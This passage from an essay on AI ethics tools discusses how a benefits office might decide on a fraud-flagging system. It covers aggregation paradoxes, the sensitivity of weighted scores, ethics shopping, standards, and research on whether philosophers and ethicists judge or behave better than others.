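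Mittelstadt's argument is the stronger of the two for tools. It is mostly about institutions, so it would apply just as much to a company that had adopted Kant's entire philosophy. But it applies less strongly to a public benefits office, which has legal duties to claimants and usually has to face appeals. Such an office resembles a hospital more than a start-up does, so the same four principles could work better there.

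### Agreeing on cases

People can also agree on a particular result, or a narrow rule, without agreeing on the general theory that explains it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements". Judges who disagree deeply about the purpose of law often still agree on how to decide a case.

A committee at the benefits office could do the same. Its members might agree that a person must read the file before anyone stops a payment. One member worries about the harm of mistakes, another thinks claimants are owed an explanation, and a third has seen how letting a machine think for them affects staff. They don't have to resolve these differences, or even mention them. Van de Poel borrows Rawls's term "overlapping consensus" for a similar situation in design, where stakeholders accept the same technical requirements but still disagree to some extent about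 the values behind them.

Such agreements are probably the most useful answer to the demand for a theory, because they let a mixed group act now. A serious weakness is that having several reasons behind an agreement doesn't make it more just. The 320 tenants could also reach one, some out of love for their families and others out of prejudice. The agreement has to include the people it would harm, or stay within a limit that protects them. It may also give little guidance on the next case, since the members never settled why they agreed.

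In *applied ethics need not mean applying ethical systems*, Levine questions whether anyone should be applying theories at all. Levine describes a kind of talk that technologists give about AI, in which the speaker runs a problem through two or three ethical "systems", gets different answers and ends with a slide about how hard ethics is. Levine suspects that this approach appeals to technical people because it treats ethics as a set of algorithms, and notes that few philosophy professors now work this way. Drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, Levine suggests that judging a situation may be more like judging a painting, where nobody can say whether a splash of red is good without seeing the whole picture. Levine prefers ethicists who work on real problems with practitioners, draw on history and literature as well as philosophy, and take responsibility for the results.

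The criticism applies fairly well to some lens-based tools, since a team can fill in every box and be no closer to a decision. But Levine's preferred approach depends on people with good judgement, and a tool is mainly for people who are not yet sure of theirs.

Casuistry, or reasoning from cases, gives them a little more guidance. People start with a case on which nearly everyone agrees and work out how closely the new one resembles it. Officials at the benefits office would all condemn software that flagged claimants for having foreign surnames, but they would accept software that flagged someone who claimed for the same child at two addresses. Counting frequent house moves as a sign of fraud falls between the two. It is more like the surname case if the burden falls mostly on seasonal workers who have done nothing wrong, and more like the double claim if moving house is good evidence that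 the individual claimant is committing fraud.

Jacobs and Huldtgren object that the cases are not enough on their own. To call two cases alike, a person needs some norm that picks out the features that matter, and casuists who leave the norm unstated make their reasoning hard to check. They are right, and the example depends on such a norm, roughly that an office should not treat people as suspects because of a group they belong to. But the officials don't need to decide between Kant and Mill to find that norm. They can find and state it while comparing the cases, and revise it when a later case shows that it was too broad.

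The method works best when one of the options is wrong. Suppose the office has already dropped the surname rule and the house-moves rule, and two acceptable systems remain. One catches slightly more fraud, and the other collects much less data. The officials may see from earlier cases that both accuracy and privacy matter. But they are unlikely to find a case in which somebody justified exactly this trade-off, so they will still have to make it themselves and give the claimants their reasons.

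## What happens when the values in a tool conflict

Two benefits offices with the same tool and equally careful staff could face this choice between accuracy and privacy and still choose different systems. A claimant who moved from one town to the other might have to hand over a year of bank statements that the first office didn't require. Some of the difference could come from the moral views in the tool, which can support different decisions. Some could come from how each office combines many answers into one decision, though people are less likely to notice this cause.

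Suppose a rescue robot can reach either five people in one collapsed building or one person in another. A consequentialist would send it to the five. A deontologist may toss a coin because all six have a right to an equal chance of rescue. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) uses a similar case to argue that any attempt to reconcile the two theories leads to contradictions, and that AI needs a new theory of what people ought to do.

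As a criticism of tools, that goes too far, because two lenses contradict each other only if each has to supply the final answer. People can accept that the number of lives and equal treatment both count, then decide how much each counts in this rescue. They still need a way to turn these considerations into one decision, and groups often do this by voting or adding up scores.

### When the votes don't fit together

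Suppose an office will release its fraud-flagging system only if the benefits outweigh the harms and the system respects claimants' rights. Three reviewers fill in the form independently.

| | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Does it respect rights? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

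Each criterion passes by two votes to one, so under the office's own rule it should release the system. But only Reviewer 1 would release it. All three reviewers have applied the rule correctly, and the office can get either decision from the same three forms by choosing which column to count.

To find a defendant liable, a court may have to decide both that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it. Each finding can have a majority even though only one judge in three accepts both and would hold the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars had already noticed in courts with several judges.

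More criteria can widen the gap. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electric shocks. Most of them think the danger is serious, most think the guard would work, and most think they could all bear the loss of pay. Yet all three vote against the plan, because each doubts a different one of these claims. With five lenses and five reviewers, every lens could pass by four votes to one even though no reviewer wanted to release the system. A tool with one criterion could not produce this result, although its reviewers might still disagree about that criterion.

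A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no method of combining yes-or-no judgments can do all of the following:

- accept any set of consistent views that the members might hold
- count every member equally
- treat every question in the same way
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group answers, including whatever follows from them.

The office therefore has to give something up. It could let one senior official decide whenever the votes conflict, with a right of appeal, but that official would have more say than the others. Or it could require a majority of more than two-thirds, which is enough to prevent contradictions among three linked questions. With three reviewers that means unanimity, so the office would have no answer to any of the questions in the table above. Such a group would get very little done, though an office that cannot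 agree to release software can at least carry on without it.

Another solution is to vote only on the criteria and apply the rule to decide whether to release the system. The office can then give claimants reasons that match its decision. If it voted on the release alone, it would refuse the system even though its records showed that the system had met both criteria. The serious drawback of voting on the criteria here is that the office would release a system that two of its three reviewers thought failed an essential condition. It would be sensible to choose the counting method before anyone fills in a form, and to treat a mismatch as a reason for the reviewers to talk again. The dot voting on the business ethics canvas avoids the problem only because the dots set the order of discussion and are not used to make the decision.

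### When the weights decide

Scores from 0 to 10 carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the office compares two designs for the fraud system and multiplies each score by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

| | Utility | Rights | Justice | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design X | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5.67 | 6.5 |
| Design Y | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.0 | 5.75 |

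Design Y wins if the three lenses (utility, rights and justice) count equally, but design X wins if utility counts for half. If rights and justice share the remaining weight equally, X overtakes Y once utility has more than 5/13 of the total, or about 38 per cent. Equal weighting gives utility 33 per cent, so an official who prefers X would need to raise its weight by only about five percentage points, and nobody could rule out that change as unreasonable.

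Some choices depend less on the exact weights. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) applies this method, known as multi-criteria decision analysis, to two imaginary systems that diagnose patients. One scores 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 2 each for privacy and fairness. The other scores 3 for accuracy and 4 each for privacy and fairness. If privacy and fairness have equal weights, the first system wins only when accuracy has more than two-thirds of the total weight. In the example, this happens only in the emergency department, where it wins by 3.4 to 3.3. People with different priorities could therefore agree on the second system almost everywhere else. An office that uses scores should publish a sensitivity analysis, which shows how far the weights can move before the winner changes.

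The scores are another weakness. A 9 for utility is better than a 5, but nobody has measured whether the gap between them is twice the gap between 5 and 7. If a stricter reviewer had given X a 7 for utility, X would still have beaten Y on that lens, but Y would have won overall under both sets of weights. The framework's paper warns that numbers can look more exact than they are, and that values that are easy to count, such as efficiency, may crowd out dignity and trust.

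### Shopping for a favourable answer

An official who prefers X may find it easier to switch to a tool that has no lens for rights than to adjust the weights. That would be a form of ethics shopping. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, describes a "market of principles and values" where companies and public bodies can choose and combine the ones they like. Floridi thinks that much of the variety comes from wording. But vague wording also lets the shopper interpret a principle to suit the product. Outsiders then find it hard to tell whether two companies follow the same principles, so they can't easily compare them or hold them to account.

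The more frameworks a company can choose from, the more easily it can get a bad product through. Suppose such a product has a 20 per cent chance of passing any given framework. If the company can try *n* frameworks and report whichever one the product passes, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67 per cent for five frameworks and 89 per cent for ten. This assumes that the frameworks are independent. Real ones overlap, so the increase would be smaller.

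If a bad product had to pass all of the same five frameworks, its chance would be only about one in 3,000. But a good product with a four in five chance of passing each framework would fail at least one of them two times out of three. So a tool can offer many frameworks without encouraging users to shop for the answer they want, as long as they have to apply all of them and cannot choose how to combine the answers once they know the results. If the rule is that every framework must approve, though, the office will reject some systems it should have accepted.

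Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, is more worried about companies that choose ethics instead of law. Wagner recalls a conference where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting. According to Wagner, the speaker took no responsibility for a scandal in which the company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blamed the British government. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) likewise describes how people have used the word "ethics" to support deregulation, and how the word has come under attack as a result.

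Wagner proposes six minimum conditions to separate serious ethics processes from shallow ones. Two of them would make it harder to shop for convenient values. An organisation should be open about why it took its decisions, and it should keep a stable list of standards and be able to justify choosing those values over others. The remaining conditions are early and regular contact with stakeholders, independent outside oversight, a guarantee that ethics will not replace human rights, and a clear statement of what happens when the organisation's commitments conflict with the law. An official could still choose a convenient list at the start, but the same list would apply to the next product, where it might be much less convenient.

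Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people from industry, activism and universities and found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics. Honest people who hold different values, or who find the same question hard, can be expected to differ somewhat, so differences between organisations are not proof of ethics shopping.

### How far reviewers agree

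Research ethics committees, which decide whether studies on people may go ahead, are a useful comparison because they apply much the same rules to much the same forms. In 2006, Angell and colleagues compared decisions on 18 British applications that three committees had each reviewed independently. The decisions were consistent for 11 applications and differed for seven. This is probably better than chance, but the sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it cannot show how often committees disagree in general.

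Committee members usually have some experience and can ask colleagues for advice. Product teams using a canvas for the first time would probably agree with each other less often, though that is a guess based on a different field. Designers could test it by giving several teams the same file on the fraud system and comparing their answers on each lens. If the teams agreed about rights and benefits but not about releasing the system, the disagreement would come from how they combined the answers. If one team thought the system respected rights and another did not, the question might be too vague, or the teams might know different facts.

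High agreement would not show that the tool was good. Five like-minded engineers may give the same answer because they have all missed the same problem. A form that approved every system with accuracy above 90 per cent would produce perfect agreement but give no guidance about claimants' rights.

### Minimums and weights set in advance

The office could require a score of at least 4 on every lens. Design X scores 3 for rights, so it would be excluded under either set of weights, however high its utility score. A minimum score suits values that people think nobody should trade away. The framework with the hospital example also treats dignity, justice and similar values as limits. It excludes any option that breaks them and uses weights only to compare the rest.

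A minimum makes some decisions much more stable, but it can also make a decision depend heavily on a single point. If a second office gave X a 4 for rights, X would stay in and could win. The minimum also has to be set at the right level. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) discusses a British parliamentary committee that wanted to ban any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out a program that diagnosed an illness more accurately than doctors but could not fully explain its diagnoses, even if every patient wanted to use it.

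Setting the weights in advance stops the official who prefers X from raising utility to 39 per cent after seeing the totals. It also ensures that two products in the same year face the same test. But fixed weights can still be bad, and there is no neutral rule for choosing them. Someone who can roughly predict the products' scores can still set the weights early to get the result they want. It would be safer if the people setting the weights included some of the claimants and did not know which products were under consideration.

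Fixed weights can also be too rigid, since the people Jakesch and colleagues surveyed changed their priorities from one setting to another. An office could set separate weights for each type of decision, but somebody would then have to decide which type a new product belongs to, and each extra set of weights would give a person shopping for a favorable result another option.

### Naming the tension

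Whittlestone and colleagues suggest starting with the conflict, which they call a tension when people seem to have to give up one important value or goal to achieve another. Two of the tensions they consider most important apply to the fraud system. One is between using data to improve a service and respecting people's privacy and autonomy. The other is between making predictions more accurate overall and treating everyone fairly, since a system can become more accurate on average while making more mistakes about a small group.

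A team that has named a tension can examine whether it is real. Sometimes nobody can get more of one value without losing some of the other, and people have to choose. But often the conflict comes from current technology or the way an organisation works. Suppose X scores badly on rights because it collects bank statements from every claimant. The designers might change it to request statements only after other evidence has raised a doubt, and to tell claimants why. If the new version scored 8, 6 and 5, it would meet the minimum on every lens and beat Y under both sets of weights, by 6.33 to 6.0 and by 6.75 to 5.75, so the argument about weights would no longer affect the decision.

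If no such change is available yet, the office can wait and fund research, but claimants and taxpayers then go without whatever good the system would have done. If the office goes ahead, Whittlestone and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis can help but is not enough, because many values are vague and hard to quantify, and the numbers can hide moral judgements. They want the public to take part extensively in such choices.

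The approach improves on a bare list of principles, but a company can misuse it by presenting a breach of the rules as a difficult dilemma. For example, Whittlestone and colleagues see a conflict between patients' privacy and earlier diagnosis of kidney injury in DeepMind's work with the Royal Free Hospital in London. The same project led to the scandal that Wagner describes. Both accounts can be accurate, because earlier diagnosis is valuable and the data still needed a legal basis. A team should check which options the law and basic rights rule out before balancing the others.

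### Deliberation, written reasons and precedents

Talking can help reviewers reach consistent majority decisions even if they never agree. According to List and Pettit, majority votes are always consistent if an odd number of reviewers can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. Suppose the three reviewers of the fraud system learn from talking that their only underlying disagreement is about how far to trust the supplier's evidence. The most trusting reviewer says yes to both criteria, the most suspicious says no to both, and the one in the middle accepts the evidence about benefits but not about rights. The majority then finds that the benefits outweigh the harms but that the system doesn't respect rights, so the office should not release it. These answers are consistent and match the middle reviewer's.

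Discussion may not bring people's views together. List and Pettit point to work by Cass Sunstein that casts doubt on how well it does this, and in many workplaces the most senior person's view tends to win. Reviewers should therefore write down their answers before they meet. If they change their minds afterwards, they can add the argument that persuaded them, which makes it easier to tell persuasion from pressure.

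Written reasons also help a group stay consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. Majorities could support the first two plans and oppose the cuts. A benefits office could become inconsistent in the same way. In January its panel rules that a person must read every file the system flags, in June it approves an update that flags five times as many files, and in September it refuses to hire more investigators. Each decision may have seemed reasonable at the time, but the office cannot carry out all three. If the panel had to explain in June how the update fitted the January ruling, it would probably notice the problem before September.

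The record should include reviewers' disagreements. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that people who evaluate the values in generative AI should report the spread of results instead of a single verdict. Ethics reviewers could do the same. A claimant learns more from "Two of three reviewers thought the system respected rights" than from "approved", and if they appeal, the third reviewer's reasons may be the most useful part of the file.

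Over the years these records become precedents. If an office has refused to treat frequent house moves as a sign of fraud, it should either refuse a similar rule about frequent job changes or explain the difference. This limits shopping for convenient principles, because an official who invents a principle for one case has to apply it to later ones. But precedents also preserve early mistakes, and the order of cases can affect the outcome. An office that starts with a shocking case of fraud may develop stricter rules than one that starts with a false accusation, even if both eventually see the same cases. Panels therefore need a way to overturn their own rulings, and should give reasons when they do.

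### Hard choices

After all this, two acceptable systems may remain, one more accurate and the other more private, with neither at least as good as the other overall. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) calls this a "hard choice" and argues against the usual explanations of what makes such choices hard.

A monist would answer the argument about small improvements by saying that officials find the choice hard because they don't know enough. Chang replies by applying the argument to desserts. A person who finds neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastier may still not prefer the pie to the sorbet after whipped cream has improved the pie. The person can hardly be missing any information, because what matters is how the desserts taste to that person at that moment.

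A second explanation is Berlin's point that the values have no common scale, which philosophers call incommensurability. Chang accepts this for many values but denies that it makes them impossible to compare. No unit measures what a slice of pie and a lifetime achievement each add to a person's life, but the achievement clearly adds more. Officials therefore can't refuse to compare two systems just because privacy and accuracy have no common unit. A system that publishes everybody's medical records is worse than one that keeps them private, even if it catches one more false claim a year.

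Chang's own explanation is that the options are on a par, like Kozlovski's two reactors, and that people can then commit to one. In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that one length or weight must be greater than, less than or equal to another, but that ethics, law and economics have all wrongly assumed that values compare in the same way. An article from the University of Oxford applies the idea to medical decisions in which relieving a child's suffering may conflict with prolonging life. It argues that even when the options are on a par, people should deliberate and choose rather than leave the decision to chance, because by deliberating they recognise how special the values are.

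The argument is weaker for a benefits office than for a diner. People are the authority on what tastes good to them, but officials are not the authority on how much a claimant's privacy matters. Chang replies that people can be certain enough to act without that authority, though she says this gets more difficult as the stakes rise. A person who commits to a career mostly bears the consequences, but when officials commit to the more accurate system, the claimants bear them. That is a strong reason to involve claimants in the choice. Officials should also be cautious about calling a choice hard, because a company could use the claim that its options were on a par to ignore a serious objection.

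Even so, the idea is useful for tools. A form could let reviewers record that two designs are on a par, so they don't have to invent a difference of 0.2 points. The office would then have to say openly that it made a choice and explain what it decided to care about most.

### The same verdict or the same procedure

If Chang is right, two offices can choose different systems without either making a mistake. A pluralist therefore can't promise that everyone with the same case will reach the same decision. A monist could promise this in principle, but only if everyone agreed on the facts and on how to measure the one basic value.

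It is more realistic to aim for consistent procedures than consistent choices. Two offices can ask the same questions, apply the same minimums, count votes the same way, hear from claimants and publish their reasons, and still choose different systems. Morley and colleagues take a similar view when they compare an ethics framework to a guardrail.

A claimant who has to hand over bank statements in one town but not in the next is unlikely to care that both offices used the same form. Treating like cases alike is part of justice, so a pluralist has to take this complaint seriously too. One answer is that towns also differ in their bus services and libraries, and people accept this if they have some say in local decisions. That answer works for modest differences between acceptable systems, but it would not excuse an office that flagged people for having foreign surnames.

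So a pluralist can promise more than procedure in two situations. If a plan clearly breaks a shared minimum, every office should reject it, whatever theory or tradition its staff prefer. And once an office has committed itself to putting privacy first, it should do the same for the next claimant in the same position, because claimants can expect equal treatment even when the office could reasonably have chosen otherwise.

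### Standards and discretion

Several practitioners told Morley and colleagues in interviews that they would prefer enforceable standards to this much freedom. Floridi also sees clear, public and shared standards as the remedy for ethics shopping. In 2019 he welcomed the European Union's new ethics guidelines for AI as the closest Europe had to such a standard, and disclosed that he belonged to the expert group that wrote them. The guidelines were voluntary, so they made ethics shopping easier to spot but didn't prevent it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by setting legal requirements for high-risk systems, including documentation and an assessment of whether each system conforms to the rules.

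The case for enforcement, like the case for public reason, is strongest where people can't leave. A claimant's treatment should not depend on which official fills in the form. A standard also gives auditors something definite to check and protects a careful supplier from losing the contract to one that saved money by skipping the difficult questions.

But somebody has to decide what goes into the standard, and that decision can remove some of the diversity the tools are meant to include. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared the priorities of public bodies, experts and private companies in AI ethics guidelines. They found that choosing minimum requirements by how often principles appear excludes many principles. For example, requiring a principle to appear in at least half of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed would keep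 privacy but drop dignity and solidarity. Few people would conclude that dignity is unimportant, and a principle may be rare because the groups who care about it most wrote few of the documents.

A standard that only requires systems to be "fair" would hide disagreement without settling it. A precise definition of fairness favors one side of a moral dispute and may suit some cases badly. Whittlestone and colleagues therefore want standards to state that values conflict, give guidance on resolving the conflicts in different situations, and accommodate different views as far as possible.

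For the fraud system, a reasonable compromise would be a few compulsory minimums, such as a ban on flagging people by ethnicity and a right to have a person review the file. The standard could also require offices to set their counting rules in advance and publish their reasons. Offices could then choose any system that met these conditions. A streaming service that recommends music could have far more freedom. Both arrangements still require judgement. For example, if the standard requires at least a 4 for rights, someone has to read about Design X and recognise that it deserves a 3.

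## Whether people need philosophical training to use an ethics tool well

To give Design X a 3 for rights, an official has to see what is wrong with collecting bank statements from every claimant. Vidgen, Hindle and Randolph wanted people to be able to use tools for such judgements without a "deep background in philosophy", but they didn't explain what that background is. It includes at least philosophical vocabulary, knowledge of moral theories, and the ability to reason well about a case.

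Ethics tools can avoid nearly all philosophical vocabulary. A philosopher might object that Design X fails to respect claimants' autonomy. An official who has never used the word "autonomy" can make the same objection by writing that people who need the money for rent can't really refuse. Plain words sometimes change the meaning slightly, as when Jakesch and colleagues replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety", but they help people understand the questions they are asked.

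Users can also do without most of the theory if the tool's designers know it well, much as drivers rely on engineers' knowledge of brakes. But these users can't tell when the designers have made a mistake. Someone who had read Kant would notice that "Do as you would be done by" is not Kant's test, and someone who knew a little utilitarianism would be wary of a question about helping "as many stakeholders as possible".

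An ethics tool can't do its users' reasoning for them. Suppose two officials have to answer the question "Does the system respect claimants' rights?" One writes "Yes, see the privacy notice on page 12." The other wonders whether claimants have really agreed to the system if refusing would mean losing their benefits. Both have followed the instructions. A better form might include a question about what happens to claimants who refuse, but someone would still have to find out and decide how much it matters. People don't necessarily learn to do this from philosophy, and a good social worker or judge may do it every day.

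### The case for asking for no training

Advocates of accessible tools usually argue that practitioners make the decisions about AI systems and few of them have studied philosophy. If a tool required training, most practitioners would not use it, and the people affected by the system could not take part. Advocates also argue that training should not be necessary, because people who aren't philosophers can tell right from wrong too.

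Practitioners make many of the decisions, often without noticing that they are moral, but they rarely make the final decision. Morley and colleagues surveyed 54 practitioners in 2021 and interviewed six. In the survey, 24 per cent thought that everyone involved in designing, developing or deploying a system should be responsible for its ethics, while only 13 per cent thought the executive team should bear some of the responsibility. Interviewees warned that without senior managers' support, people who feel responsible risk retaliation and burnout. An accessible tool for engineers will not achieve much if the managers who can overrule them never use it.

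Few practitioners have philosophical training. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons: computing degrees are already full, departments lack ethics specialists, and many computer scientists would rather not teach ethics. But this shortage doesn't show that people can use an ethics tool well without training.

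The practitioners in the 2021 survey were reasonably confident that they could design AI products ethically. Yet when they named the principles their companies claimed to follow, privacy and security came top with 41 per cent, and autonomy and solidarity came bottom with 7 per cent. Interviewees repeatedly defined ethical AI as AI "that isn't biased". Some of the confidence may therefore come from considering only a few ethical issues. One interviewee was more doubtful about the right thing to do, saying "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". The sample was small and came from social media and mailing lists, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

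The argument about exclusion is stronger. A seasonal worker can easily explain why frequent house moves are an unreliable sign of fraud, which a team of engineers might not think of. If the benefits office heard only from people who had passed an ethics course, it would lose that knowledge and treat claimants as less than equal. This is a reason not to require training of participants, but the person who writes the questions or leads the discussion may still need it. Mepham and colleagues made this distinction with the ethical matrix, which anyone can help to fill in but which they recommend setting up with professional advice.

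That leaves the claim that ordinary people are already competent. Philosophers have argued about it for decades.

### Whether there are moral experts

In the mid-20th century, several leading British philosophers denied that their subject could tell anyone what to do. A. J. Ayer thought that moral judgements express attitudes and can't be true or false, so a philosopher can analyse them but has no special authority to make them. C. D. Broad held that people can no more learn to act rightly from ethical theory than learn golf from the mathematics of a ball's flight.

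*Moral Experts* (Singer, 1972) argues against this view. It responds in part to Gilbert Ryle, who had claimed that an honest person is not an expert at anything, because being honest is a matter of caring about honesty. Singer replied that honesty is simple only until it conflicts with something else. For example, someone overpaid by a wealthy man might have to choose between telling him and giving the money to famine relief. A person who cares about both honesty and charity still has to work out what to do by gathering facts, selecting the relevant ones, combining them with a moral position, and watching for bias, such as a meat-eater's wish to find that eating meat is fine. Singer expected people who know moral concepts and arguments and have plenty of time to reach a sound conclusion more often than people who have neither.

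This is convincing, but much of the advantage Singer describes comes from time and information, not philosophy. An official who has a week with the file and talks to some claimants may well judge the fraud software better than a philosophy professor who has an hour. An employer who wants good answers from an ethics tool could start by giving people more time to use it.

In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) says that philosophers can also help by pointing out when people's beliefs don't fit together. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet most don't condemn those who fail to save a child in a poor country at a similar cost. To be consistent, a person must change one of these beliefs or find a relevant difference between the cases, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which belief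 to change. An ethics tool can help people notice such conflicts by asking a plain question, such as "Have you ever decided a similar case differently, and if so, why?"

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several common arguments against moral expertise, including the argument that philosophers disagree too much to be experts. Archard instead objects that even a well-developed moral theory ultimately rests on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers may have limited expertise in developing these rules into a full set of judgements, but Archard thinks they should not want others to defer to them, for reasons of personal autonomy and democracy. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, tries to refute the argument from common-sense morality.

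One difficulty with that argument is that people who start from the same rules may not be equally good at applying them. Officials in a benefits office may all speak fluent English, but some will write much clearer letters than others. Archard's point about deference is harder to answer. Even if an ethicist reasons better than the officials, claimants are entitled to reasons they can examine, and the ethicist's approval is not such a reason. Ethics tools mostly avoid this problem because they ask people to think a question through rather than accept an expert's answer.

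Other writers doubt that academic training provides the right kind of expertise. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley approach moral expertise through tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't fully put into words. If good moral judgement is partly tacit, neither a written tool nor a textbook can pass on all of it. Bioethics Today's *A Response to* distinguishes the ability to write academic ethics from the ability to have a useful conversation with people outside the field. An ethicist who leads a workshop needs the second ability, which a doctorate doesn't guarantee.

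Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that people associate moral experts with good character and concern for others, and consider formal education less important for moral experts than for other experts. That may explain why appointing a philosopher does not reassure a company's critics. But a kind person can still misjudge a complicated system, so the finding is better evidence of whom people trust than of who judges well.

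### Whether expertise protects against bias

In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other academics pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. If philosophical training improves moral judgement, philosophers should be harder to sway with irrelevant details like this.

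In a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested expertise under conditions more likely to reveal any benefit. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked a random half of the participants to reflect carefully, made them wait 15 seconds before answering, and encouraged them to imagine other versions of each case.

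The first puzzles were versions of the trolley problem, which most of the philosophers already knew. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, somebody can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another, somebody can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path. Of the participants who saw the switch case first, 24 per cent rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw the pushing case first. Neither being a philosopher nor being told to reflect significantly changed the size of this effect. Even among professors who specialised in ethics, the share rose from 26 to 56 per cent in a comparison that also included a version with a trapdoor instead of a push. That group was small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

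The other puzzles varied the wording. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. They can save 200 for certain, or take a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise save no one. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others how many would die, although the outcomes were the same. A second puzzle, about a nuclear accident, worked the same way. The table combines participants' answers to whichever of these two puzzles they saw first.

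| | Chose the gamble when the options described deaths | Chose the gamble when the options described lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

The wording shifted the philosophers' answers by 47 percentage points and the others' by 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants could be defended if they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than it looks. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second puzzle each person saw, and it didn't. Experts would probably also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

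This gives tool designers reason to worry about the order of the lenses on a canvas, whoever fills it in. It also suggests some simple remedies. If a supplier reports that its software does not flag 96 per cent of honest claimants, the form could require the supplier to restate this as wrongly flagging 4 in every 100. Two reviewers could also go through the lenses in opposite orders and compare their answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how people meet a choice, or giving them feedback, may reduce bias more than training in logic does.

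The experiment is weaker evidence about slow, careful work. Participants in the reflection group spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, whereas a review panel might discuss the fraud software for days and have to defend its reasons in writing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. So training could make people better at criticizing arguments without making their first impressions more reliable. If so, an office would get more from a philosopher by asking for comments on a written case than by asking for a score.

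### Whether ethicists behave better

People can also judge a case correctly and then do the wrong thing. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) bring together their studies of how ethics professors behave. When they sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, ethicists answered 62 per cent, other philosophers 59 per cent, and professors in other fields 58 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Rust also counted the cups and rubbish that audiences left behind at philosophy conferences and found no general difference between ethics sessions and others. Among books that were off the shelf in academic libraries, 8.5 per cent of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books.

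When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 measures, they found that ethicists fell short of the relevant norm in 20.8 per cent of observations and other philosophers in 21.1 per cent. Some of the norms are debatable, and the measures are a mixed collection, chosen partly for convenience. According to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019), other researchers repeated the survey part of this work with 417 German-speaking professors. Schwitzgebel has since cited that study as further evidence that ethicists behave no better than their peers.

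*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports a survey that compared what professors believed with what they did. It covered 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with only 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy who said the same.

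Ethicists could still be good at assessing fraud software, just as a doctor who smokes can still recognise lung disease. But this evidence gives reason to doubt that people who have studied ethics will behave well at work without outside pressure. If a panel's training leads it to conclude that Design X is unacceptable, the office still needs a rule that stops the purchase.

### Whether a short course can change anything

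A single class on one ethical topic has changed what students buy, though lifelong study of ethics may have no visible effect on professors' conduct. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. The first read a ten-page article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video. The second did much the same on charitable giving. The researchers then examined campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases (at least $4.99) that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second. Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change.

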